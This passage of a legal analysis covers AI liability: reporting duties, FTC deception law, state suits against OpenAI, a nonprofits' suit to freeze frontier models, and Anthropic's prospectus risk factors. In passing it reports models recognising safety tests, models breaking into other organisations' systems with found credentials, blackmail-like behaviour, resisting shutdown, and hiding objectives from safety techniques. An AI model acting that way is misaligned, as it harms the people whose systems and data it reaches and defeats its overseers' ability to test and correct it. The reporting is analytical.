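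Drugs mostly injure the people who take them, whereas AI can also injure bystanders who never agreed to the risk. Drug trials also do not test deliberate misuse, whereas AI models face attackers who search for the rare prompts that make a model fail and then share those prompts.

A drug also cannot detect that it is in a trial. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes produced text identifying a safety test as a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. Randomising users does not solve this problem for behaviour that appears only in rare, high-stakes situations. This may be the most serious objection, because people who trust a drug without knowing how it works assume that it will affect future patients much as it affected the people in the trial.

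Hollingsworth LLP, whose clients include drug companies, argues that testing provides significant protection but also creates "huge financial barriers" to new treatments. The largest AI companies could afford a similar system more easily than their smaller rivals. An AI regulator might also come to depend on the companies it oversees. Lau and Seifert report that industry fees supplied 69.2 per cent of the FDA's budget for regulating human drugs in 2024, and cite research suggesting that regularly renegotiating the fees has given the industry more influence.

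Most of these objections concern approval before sale. They apply much less to standard labels and compulsory reporting, which are designed on the assumption that the tests missed something.

### AI reporting duties in late 2026

The EU has the broadest duty. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system led to directly or indirectly. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began. A separate rule in the Act usually allows up to 15 days to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the main duties for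 those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review, so that rule has little practical effect yet.

The United States has no general federal duty to report injuries linked to chatbots, but federal rules cover some products. Manufacturers of medical devices, including those that use AI, must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, normally within 30 days. Companies that operate automated vehicles must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, which mostly means catastrophic harm and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers large developers, is due to take effect in January 2027. Starting in July 2027, a California law on companion chatbots will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

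Any wider duty would need a threshold, and the FDA has already had trouble choosing one for clinical trials. *Causality Assessment in Premarketing Drug Clinical Trials* reports that in 2003 the agency proposed a definition covering any reaction for which a causal link "cannot be ruled out". The proposal was unpopular, and the final 2010 rule instead required evidence suggesting that the drug was responsible. The broader wording would work even worse for chatbots, because many ChatGPT users would develop a psychotic disorder even if chatbots had no effect, and a developer could rule out a link in very few of those cases.

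The man who broke into his neighbour's garage after three weeks of talking to a chatbot became delusional and was badly hurt. If he had taken a new drug instead and its maker had learned of this, the maker would have had 15 days to tell the FDA. The developer of a general chatbot in the United States would probably not have to tell any regulator.

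## Consumer protection: admissions set against safety claims

A state attorney general can sue a developer over its advertising without proving that its chatbot was defective or that anyone was hurt. In such a case, unlike in an injury suit, the attorney general compares an executive's admission of limited understanding with the company's safety claims and asks what basis the company had for them.

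### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement:

- The company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something else that is likely to mislead.
- It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. If an advertisement targets a particular group, such as parents, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would read it.
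- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material.

The FTC does not have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone. Florida's test is similar. Its attorney general's *Complaint* against OpenAI defines a deceptive act as one "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to that consumer's detriment. But Florida can collect penalties of up to $10,000 per violation only if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

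### Claims without a reasonable basis

Since a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy, the FTC has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. It reasons that consumers assume a company has checked the facts it states. If a heater's maker prints "switches off within two seconds of tipping over" without testing it, the claim is deceptive even if it is true. How much evidence the company needs depends on how much a false claim would harm consumers, how expensive the tests are, and what experts in the field would consider enough.

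A developer's admission that its tests cannot show how dangerous a model is can be very useful to a state challenging the company's safety claims. The state has to prove only that the company had too little evidence to call the model safe, not that the model is dangerous. An admission that the developer cannot explain how the model works helps much less, because test results alone can support a claim such as "refuses 99 per cent of requests for bomb-making instructions".

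Regulators have already applied this rule to AI. The FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, and the order became final in 2025. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. To support that figure at the usual confidence level, by the 3/*n* rule, it would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Texas concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate, which Pieces denied. Both cases settled, so no judge ruled on how much testing an AI company needs.

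Private plaintiffs often cannot use the rule. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a case about homeopathic remedies, a California appeal court held that a private plaintiff must prove that a claim is false or misleading. Only public officials can demand the seller's evidence. An admission of inadequate measurement is therefore more useful to California's attorney general than to a ChatGPT subscriber who sues.

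### Half-truths, boasts and opinions

A company can mislead people with a true statement if it omits a fact that would change what they take from it. Suppose 98 per cent of a chatbot's conversations with distressed teenagers are short, and it gives a dangerous reply in 0.1 per cent of those. The other 2 per cent are long, and it gives one in 10 per cent of those. The overall rate is

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.10 ≈ 0.003

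The company could truthfully advertise that 99.7 per cent of these conversations contained no dangerous reply, but the claim would badly mislead a parent whose son talks to the chatbot all night.

In 1984 the FTC held that International Harvester's silence about a danger in its tractors was unfair but not deceptive. The tractors could spray hot fuel at a driver who opened the fuel cap, and the company knew this for years before it warned owners properly. The FTC found no deception because the company had said nothing that the omission made misleading. A developer that never mentions long conversations may be in the same position, though calling the chatbot "safe" would weaken its defence against a deception claim.

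The law also permits puffery, meaning boasts so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on them, such as "the friendliest chatbot in the world." Calling a chatbot "safe for children" probably is not puffery, since parents may act on the claim. Opinions also receive some protection, but under the FTC's policy an opinion can be deceptive if the speaker does not honestly hold it or if it implies false facts.

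### Pairing a safety claim with an admission

OpenAI posted on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida cites the post, which was still online on 1 June 2026. In August 2025 OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations.

The two statements conflict only in part. A seat belt "helps keep" passengers safe even though some die in crashes, and OpenAI could say that it promised only to help. But "by default" suggests to a parent that the protection works without her doing anything, and she would probably assume that it lasts the whole conversation. If the safeguards weaken just when a troubled teenager has become most attached to the chatbot, the overall impression is misleading.

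OpenAI's best reply is that the admission was out of date. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, and the next month it reported that its latest models behaved as intended in more than 95 per cent of long conversations chosen for their difficulty. This is real evidence, but it did not concern teenagers specifically, and a failure rate of up to 5 per cent is hard to call safe when the subject is suicide. Florida would need to find out what tests of teenagers' accounts OpenAI had run by the time it published the LinkedIn post. The admission gives the state a good reason to ask for those tests, but it is not evidence of their results.

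The two statements also had different audiences. A parent who saw the reassuring post had little reason to look for a technical one from the year before. Newspaper coverage of the admission would not normally cure a misleading advertisement either. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company mailed people cheques for about $3.50, and anyone who cashed one was signed up for a monthly internet service. The small print on the back explained this, but a federal appeal court still found the mailing deceptive. A disclosure on a company blog is therefore unlikely to be enough, since even one on the same piece of paper can fail. Wide coverage can still help the company indirectly, because people who already know that chatbots make mistakes may read "reliable" more sceptically.

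Other pairs vary a good deal:

| Safety or quality claim | Admission from the same company | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safety is "core to our mission" | Altman, 2015: AI will probably "lead to the end of the world" | No. One is an aim and the other a prediction, made before OpenAI existed |
| Altman, 2025: GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | ChatGPT's standing notice that it can make mistakes | Somewhat. Experts make mistakes too, but rarely invent their sources; a court might also treat the claim as puffery |
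| Pichai, 2023: Bard was safe for society | Pichai, in the same interview: people in the field cannot fully explain the technology | Hardly. Viewers heard both |
| Anthropic: "We build reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems" | Amodei, 2025: "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" | Yes, at least for "interpretable" |

Anthropic's two statements contradict each other most directly, but the company has also described its mission as "to create" such systems, which is only an aim. Few people choose a chatbot because it is interpretable. A bank might, and section 5 can protect business customers as well as individuals. But the bank would have to explain why it believed a line on Anthropic's website over a well-known essay by the company's chief executive.

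### Florida's suit against OpenAI

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and Altman in state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. Four of his ten claims rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others include negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance. In the deception claim, he alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, adequately tested and able to carry out complex tasks. He also objects that ChatGPT uses "I" and emotional language, as if it were human.

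Some of the advertisements Uthmeier attacks are about ChatGPT's competence. One campaign showed it helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and another showed it helping a family tamale business with pricing, computer code and staff problems. He complains that the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. That omission is deceptive only if they implied that a farmer could rely on the answers without checking them, which is plausible but not obvious.

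Some of the admissions in the *Complaint* are stronger evidence than others. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI warned that unsafe requests could lead the model to produce "undesirable content such as giving advice on committing crimes", which is good evidence that the company knew of a specific danger. Uthmeier also links Adam Raine's death to OpenAI's acknowledgement that GPT-4o gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses, but that admission concerns an update released after he died. The Raines' own suit has the same problem.

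Statements about testing make a better pair. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety tests on GPT-4o into one week to launch before Google, and that its safety team later called the process "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". If Florida can find a public statement from the same period telling customers that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, the admission and the safety claim would be about the same tests of the same model. The team's remarks reached the public through the press, so the state would still need a witness or an internal document to prove them.

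On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case is decided. He wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails" (quoted in Slashdot, *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, 2026). *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT, restrict its human-like manner, and forbid OpenAI to misrepresent its safety, reliability and accuracy.

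Uthmeier also bases this request on OpenAI's own words. According to *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026), he says the company has admitted that it cannot regulate its own technology. That claim goes further than the best-known admissions. Pachocki's remark about unsolved alignment and monitoring, for example, concerns future models more than the ChatGPT that Floridians use today.

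Uthmeier also argues that the defendants have "publicly endorsed" such an order and "asked the government to tie them to the mast". The argument is clever because Altman had just supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but an executive can want a rule for every company without agreeing to one that binds only his own. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, made a similar point in reply, saying that OpenAI wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). He did not address the accusation that OpenAI's advertisements were misleading.

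The motion also cites press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models misbehaved. Walker and Lotz note that most of the incidents investigated so far had caused no known real-world harm. By then OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause may make an injunction seem less urgent, although a judge could reasonably worry that OpenAI could resume training because the pause was voluntary.

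Florida's deception claim does not fit its most ambitious request, which is to restrict OpenAI's development of models. The natural remedy for a misleading statement is an order to withdraw or correct it. If OpenAI stopped calling ChatGPT safe, the deception would end and the company could go on training models. To restrict development, Uthmeier has to rely on his claims of unfairness and public nuisance, for which he must prove harm. The motion was still pending on 13 November.

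### The October suits by other states

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, in the closely matching complaints that Bernard and Hendrix described. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, accused the company of deceiving residents about ChatGPT's safety (*Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). Texas sued separately on 23 October.

Admissions may matter more in Arizona and Texas than in Florida when OpenAI is accused of failing to disclose something. Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act covers the omission of a material fact if the seller intended people to rely on the omission. The Texas statute covers a failure to disclose information the seller knew at the time, if the seller withheld it to persuade someone to buy. An admission dated before the sale could prove knowledge, but it would not prove intent. OpenAI could respond that it published the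 danger on its blog, which a company trying to hide it would not usually do.

No ruling on the merits of any of these suits had been reported by mid-November. Because so many state courts have similar claims before them, OpenAI could win in one and lose in another over the same advertisement, which would give it a reason to seek a joint settlement.

### The FTC's investigation

On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). A source told ABC News that the investigation broadly covered the safety of AI systems (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), the agency had opened the investigation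 in the summer and was looking at allegedly unfair or deceptive practices. The agency also planned to seek information from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

On 14 October the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, for documents about safety incidents. Its lawyers could use the documents to compare what engineers knew on a given date with what the company was advertising that day. That comparison would be better evidence than a remark on a podcast, but it could also help the companies if their records show careful testing.

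The FTC could act without finding any false statement, because section 5 separately prohibits unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The unfairness standard fits an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's website better than deception does, because the patients whose data it takes may never have seen an advertisement for the agent. The FTC usually cannot collect civil penalties for a first violation of section 5 itself, so an order restricting future claims or practices, with penalties if the company breaks it, is more likely than a large immediate fine. The FTC had not announced any finding of wrongdoing.

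### The nonprofits' case against five developers

Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed a suit in San Francisco on 12 November that is the best test so far of whether admissions can make a company liable. They call frontier models "black boxes that Defendants do not fully understand" and argue that the companies therefore cannot protect the public. The states quote admissions to show that advertising was false, but the nonprofits accept the companies' warnings as true ("Defendants are not wrong") and argue that a business that creates such dangers is unlawful.

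Reports differ slightly on the order the plaintiffs want. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes a ban on developing or deploying new models. *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a ban on more capable systems and on using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into them. Under the second, narrower ban, the companies could keep selling and repairing their current models.

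California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Under the word "unlawful", a plaintiff can sue over a company's violation of some other law, even if that other law gives her no right to sue. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
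- trying to build AI that matches human intelligence or far exceeds it (superintelligence)
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing AI that breaks into other people's computers
- releasing AI that its developer may be unable to contain

The hacking claim has the clearest legal basis, because federal and California statutes already prohibit unauthorised access to computers. But those statutes generally require the access to be intentional or knowing. The company's admission that it cannot control its agents, which the nonprofits rely on most, could therefore weaken this claim, because it suggests that the company did not intend what the agents did. No statute in force forbids developing superintelligence, and the federal bill that would forbid it has not passed.

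The nonprofits must therefore rely on their argument that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is itself unlawful in California. Their most useful precedent is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), in which a California appeal court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous. AI executives' warnings could help prove similar knowledge. But the lead was already on the walls of identifiable houses, whereas most of the harm the nonprofits fear has not happened. Oklahoma's Supreme Court also refused to extend public nuisance law to opioid marketing in 2021, although that decision does not bind California courts.

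### Standing, free speech and the limits of a court

Attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf, but private plaintiffs need standing, a sufficient personal stake in the case. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The nonprofits can cite *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, though time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. A group that had to retrain parents or schools because of existing chatbots could probably qualify. Showing a loss caused by superintelligence would be harder, since nobody has released a superintelligent system. The companies may also argue that private plaintiffs alleging a public nuisance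 must show a special injury that the general public does not share.

The companies will probably invoke free speech. The First Amendment does not stop a plaintiff from using a speaker's words as evidence of what they knew, and it does not protect misleading advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court treated Nike's public statements about its factories as commercial speech, even though they were part of a political debate. The states can use similar reasoning against OpenAI's safety claims.

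An order against future models is more vulnerable. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court struck down an injunction that had closed a newspaper as a public nuisance, because the injunction blocked publication in advance. A developer could argue that an order forbidding it to release a model likewise blocks the model's output in advance. The nonprofits could answer that they want to stop dangerous conduct, such as hacking, whatever message it carries. That answer is fairly good for agents that act on computer systems but weaker for a chatbot that only produces text. Conway left open in *Garcia* whether chatbot output counts as speech.

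A judge would also have to supervise the order and decide what counts as a "more capable" model. A new version might write better code but give worse medical advice, and the developer could make an old model more capable by giving it better software tools. California courts sometimes decline to grant relief under the Unfair Competition Law when doing so would require them to settle complex policy questions that belong to a legislature or regulator. The nonprofits can reply that Congress has not acted and that courts regularly shut down dangerous businesses. A limited order, such as one to keep test agents off the open internet, would be much easier to write and enforce. The companies also face legal risk if they cooperate to slow down. Bot Mutiny mentions another suit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to do so.

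### A stated fear and an unlawful act

Much of the evidence in the nonprofits' introduction consists of statements of fear. They quote Musk comparing AI to "summoning the demon", and Amodei giving a chance of about 25 per cent that things go "really, really badly". Neither remark concerns a particular model, a missing precaution or an injury. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledging "many important concerns" about superhuman AI, but almost anyone could say that without having done anything wrong.

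Courts can sometimes act on a danger before it causes harm. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical waste site and remove the waste, although the feared disaster had not occurred. Experts had testified about the buried waste, the old mine beneath the site, and how the chemicals could leak or explode. One justice added that a lower probability of harm should be enough when the harm would be severe, a standard close to the one the nonprofits need.

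They would still have to show how much the defendants add to the risk. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe when these companies continue and *p′* is the chance when a court stops them, the order reduces the risk by

p − p′

Amodei's 25 per cent is at best an estimate of *p*. If *p′* were 20 per cent, the order would reduce the risk by 5 percentage points, which would be an enormous benefit if the catastrophe is human extinction. But if less careful developers elsewhere took the lead, *p′* could be higher than *p*, and the order would increase the risk. No executive's admission establishes which of these is true. The documented break-ins are less dramatic, but the nonprofits can tie them to particular companies, systems and missing safeguards.

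## Warnings written for investors

AI executives can choose what to admit in essays and interviews, but securities law requires a company selling shares to the American public to tell buyers about the main risks, including any that come from not understanding its own product. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, contains a prospectus, the document that investors receive before they buy. On 18 November, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) declared the statement effective and the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). The SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, as its cover states, but investors can sue if the document is misleading.

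### Why securities law rewards an admission

SEC rules require a registration statement to include a section headed "Risk Factors", which describes the main things that make the shares risky. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a buyer can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that it needed to include. The buyer does not have to prove that the company was careless or meant to deceive. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot use this defence.

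A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should decide whether a possible event is material by weighing its probability against its size, much as in Hand's formula for negligence. A small chance of an accident that would ruin the company can therefore be material.

The sums at stake are large. Damages under section 11 are usually the price the buyer paid, up to the offering price, minus what the share is worth when she sues. Suppose Anthropic had left out a serious safety problem, and the shares fell to $60 when it came to light. Someone who bought at $83 could claim $23 a share. So could someone who paid $97.17, the closing price on the first day of trading according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), because the law ignores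 anything paid above the offering price. If every share in the offering qualified, the total would be

980 million × $23 ≈ $22.5 billion

although the company could reduce this by proving that part of the fall had other causes. If leaving out a sentence about weak tests made Anthropic just 1 percentage point more likely to lose such a case, the omission would cost it $225 million on average. Silence would pay only if the sentence added more than that to what the company expected to pay people its models injure.

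Warnings also protect a company from liability for its predictions. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as sales forecasts, that come with meaningful cautionary language. But the safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. In such an offering, Anthropic would have to rely on an older, judge-made doctrine, under which a prediction is not misleading if the document "bespeaks caution".

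*In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993) shows why warnings to investors need to be specific. Investors had bought bonds to finance the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus expressed a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but it did not. A federal appeal court rejected the investors' claims because the prospectus also gave specific reasons for doubt, including strong competition and the casino's lack of an operating history. The court added that a blanket warning that the investment has risks would not normally be enough. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had a reason to write specific warnings, which are also the most useful kind to an injured user's lawyer.

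### What Anthropic conceded

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, nearly five hours' reading for an ordinary reader. Those of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ran to 50,400 words, and Meta's to 15,600. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28 per cent. SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250 pages, at most 15 per cent, although they had to cover rockets and satellite internet as well as AI. Length is weak evidence of candour, since lawyers add risks mainly to protect their client. OpenAI's prospectus would be a closer comparison. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that OpenAI's lawyers were working on a listing in September. The article also printed a mock risk factor offering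 "no guarantee" that the company's products would not bring down civilisation.

Anthropic's real version is nearly as stark. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In other passages, Anthropic also admits limits to what it knows, which it does not do in that warning. The political blogger P.M. Carpenter (2026) quotes some of these passages at length in *Anthropic's IPO statement*.

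| Kind of admission | What Anthropic told investors | Fact or possibility? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete control | Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests | Fact | Mills |
| Incomplete control | AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down | Fact | Mills |
| Incomplete control | Misaligned models used inside the company could end up "operating outside of our intended controls" | Possibility | Nolan |
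| Inadequate measurement | Its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives | Fact | Nolan |
| Inadequate measurement | Its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline as a result" | Possibility | Nolan |
| Inadequate measurement | Flaws could pass from one version of Claude to the next in ways "difficult to detect or remediate" | Possibility | Carpenter |
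| Inadequate measurement | It may notice that its progress has sped up sharply only after this has happened | Possibility | Carpenter |

The passages reporters quoted contain little about developers' inability to explain how their models work, the admission Amodei is best known for. This may be because investors care more about whether a model will cause an expensive accident than about why it produced one word rather than another.

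Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amendment added a sentence about the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on when its models need stronger safeguards. In it, Anthropic said that, according to its internal estimates, it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which would trigger extra safety rules. This warning is much more useful than a general remark about fast progress because it refers to a defined threshold and estimates that a court could order the company to produce.

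### Liability for agents, and who would pay

In late September, a month before the public filing, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* relayed a Reuters report on the prospectus. Anthropic's agents can have deep access to a customer's systems and run for days with little supervision, so they might delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. Anthropic warned that the limits on liability in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" in such cases. Even an enforceable limit would bind only the customer who signed the contract, not a third party whose records the agent deleted.

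Anthropic also told investors that it is legally unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. That fairly describes the rulings so far and is more cautious than OpenAI's argument in San Francisco that ChatGPT is simply a service. That month, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was more definite about who is responsible, rejecting the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggesting that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result nobody foresaw.

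The passages on insurance matter most to people who might be hurt in a large accident. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. The company also doubts whether its present policies provide "sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and it has promised to cover some other parties' losses with no upper limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

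The victims of a catastrophe could therefore win in court and still not collect. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the share sale, but Rijo puts its purchase commitments and leases, most of them for computing, at about $895 billion. If the company became insolvent, victims would have to share what was left with suppliers and other creditors. The warning also raises a problem for Weil's proposal to make liability insurance compulsory. If insurers lack the capacity, compulsory insurance would protect victims only up to the limit insurers were willing to sell.

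### Warning of a risk that has already occurred

A company can mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. In April and July its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors, which described such problems as possibilities, had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021) that investors had a plausible claim. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

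The Ninth Circuit went further in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023). Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that outsiders could misuse people's data, although it had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already done so. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet hurt its business, so the risk it had warned about was still in the future. The court let the investors' claim proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it, so the Ninth Circuit's rule still applies in California. The Sixth Circuit has been more willing to treat risk factors as statements only about the future.

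Both suits relied on a securities law that requires investors to show that the company acted deliberately or recklessly. Section 11 has no such requirement, so the same kind of mistake in a prospectus would be riskier for the company.

Anthropic's lawyers appear to have drafted with this rule in mind. They disclosed that four models had broken into computers, rather than warning only that a model might, so an investor would have little basis for complaining that Anthropic had presented break-ins as hypothetical. In one incident they described, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information.

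But Anthropic also told investors that it had found no evidence that these models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Because that statement is about the past, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine would not protect it. If an engineer reported such evidence before the registration statement took effect on 18 November, Anthropic could be liable for the statement despite the 93 pages of warnings around it.

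The word "may" is riskier in two other places. Anthropic wrote that its ability to measure alignment "may decline", although Hubinger, who leads some of that work, had posted in early September that auditing was "starting to get really hard". An investor could argue that the decline had already begun. Anthropic could reasonably answer that a task can get harder without its results getting worse, and that it told investors as a fact that models were getting better at evading some techniques. The accuracy of the other sentence, about "imminently" meeting the policy's threshold, depends more on dates. It was accurate on 2 November if the company had not yet crossed the threshold. If Anthropic crossed it in the next 16 days, the final version needed updating.

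### What an injured user could do with the filing

A person hurt by Claude cannot sue under section 11 unless she also bought shares. In an injury suit, she could still use the prospectus as evidence of what Anthropic knew, since a court can admit it against the company just as it can admit Amodei's speeches. Unlike a speech, the prospectus is part of a registration statement that the chief executive, the senior finance officers and a majority of the board must sign. Their signatures would help her tie the company's knowledge to its leaders, as California requires for punitive damages.

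The difficulty is that lawyers wrote the risk factors for investors and made many of them very broad. How much a passage proves about the company's knowledge depends on how likely Anthropic was to print it anyway:

odds after reading = odds before × P(passage, if the company knew) / P(passage, if it did not)

Almost any AI company would warn that its safeguards might fail, so the warning is weak evidence that a company knows of a specific failure. If 95 per cent of companies that knew of one would print the warning, and 90 per cent of those that did not would also print it, reading it multiplies the odds that the company knew by only about 1.06. The account of the stolen password is much stronger evidence, because a company that knew of no such incident would have no reason to describe one.

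Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic also told investors that people had used its models in ways that could lead to self-harm or violence, despite its safeguards. A bereaved family could cite this disclosure if a user harmed himself in 2027, because Anthropic could not plausibly call that kind of harm unforeseeable. The disclosure would be much weaker evidence for an injury in 2025, and the family would need documents from discovery to show when Anthropic learned of the earlier cases.

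Like Amodei's essays, the prospectus is not a warning to ordinary users. Anthropic would have a stronger argument that it had warned a business customer if the customer's lawyers had studied the prospectus before the customer gave an AI agent access to its payroll.

### Investors and everyone else

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. He calls for a second kind of prospectus. Direct Message News argues that the situation is unfair because investors are warned about what they are buying, while other people face the same danger without being asked.

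Chakravorti's complaint about content is only partly right, since Anthropic did tell investors about chemical weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance by authoritarian governments. But it presented these mainly as threats to its business, whereas a parent would want to know what could happen to her child. Ortutay quotes the company's warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", after which the company said that this could harm its business.

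Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic softened its account even for investors. He complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment as a fairly ordinary problem and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. This is a serious criticism from someone who had praised Pachocki's blunt essay seven weeks earlier. It suggests that legal pressure to disclose is not enough to make a company speak plainly.

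Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company isn't hiding from the public any risks it discloses to investors. Anyone can read the prospectus, and the company discusses the same risks elsewhere. Amodei's essays are more alarming than the prospectus, and Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, which is a long report on tests and known problems.

But the public has fewer ways to enforce those other documents. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish reports on their most capable models and has prohibited materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Shareholders can sue over a misleading system card if it affected the share price, but they must prove intent or recklessness. A parent who read the same card and let her son use Claude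 would have to rely on consumer protection or tort law. Chakravorti's second prospectus would be much more useful to its intended readers if they could sue over omissions.

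## What admissions of ignorance do to public trust

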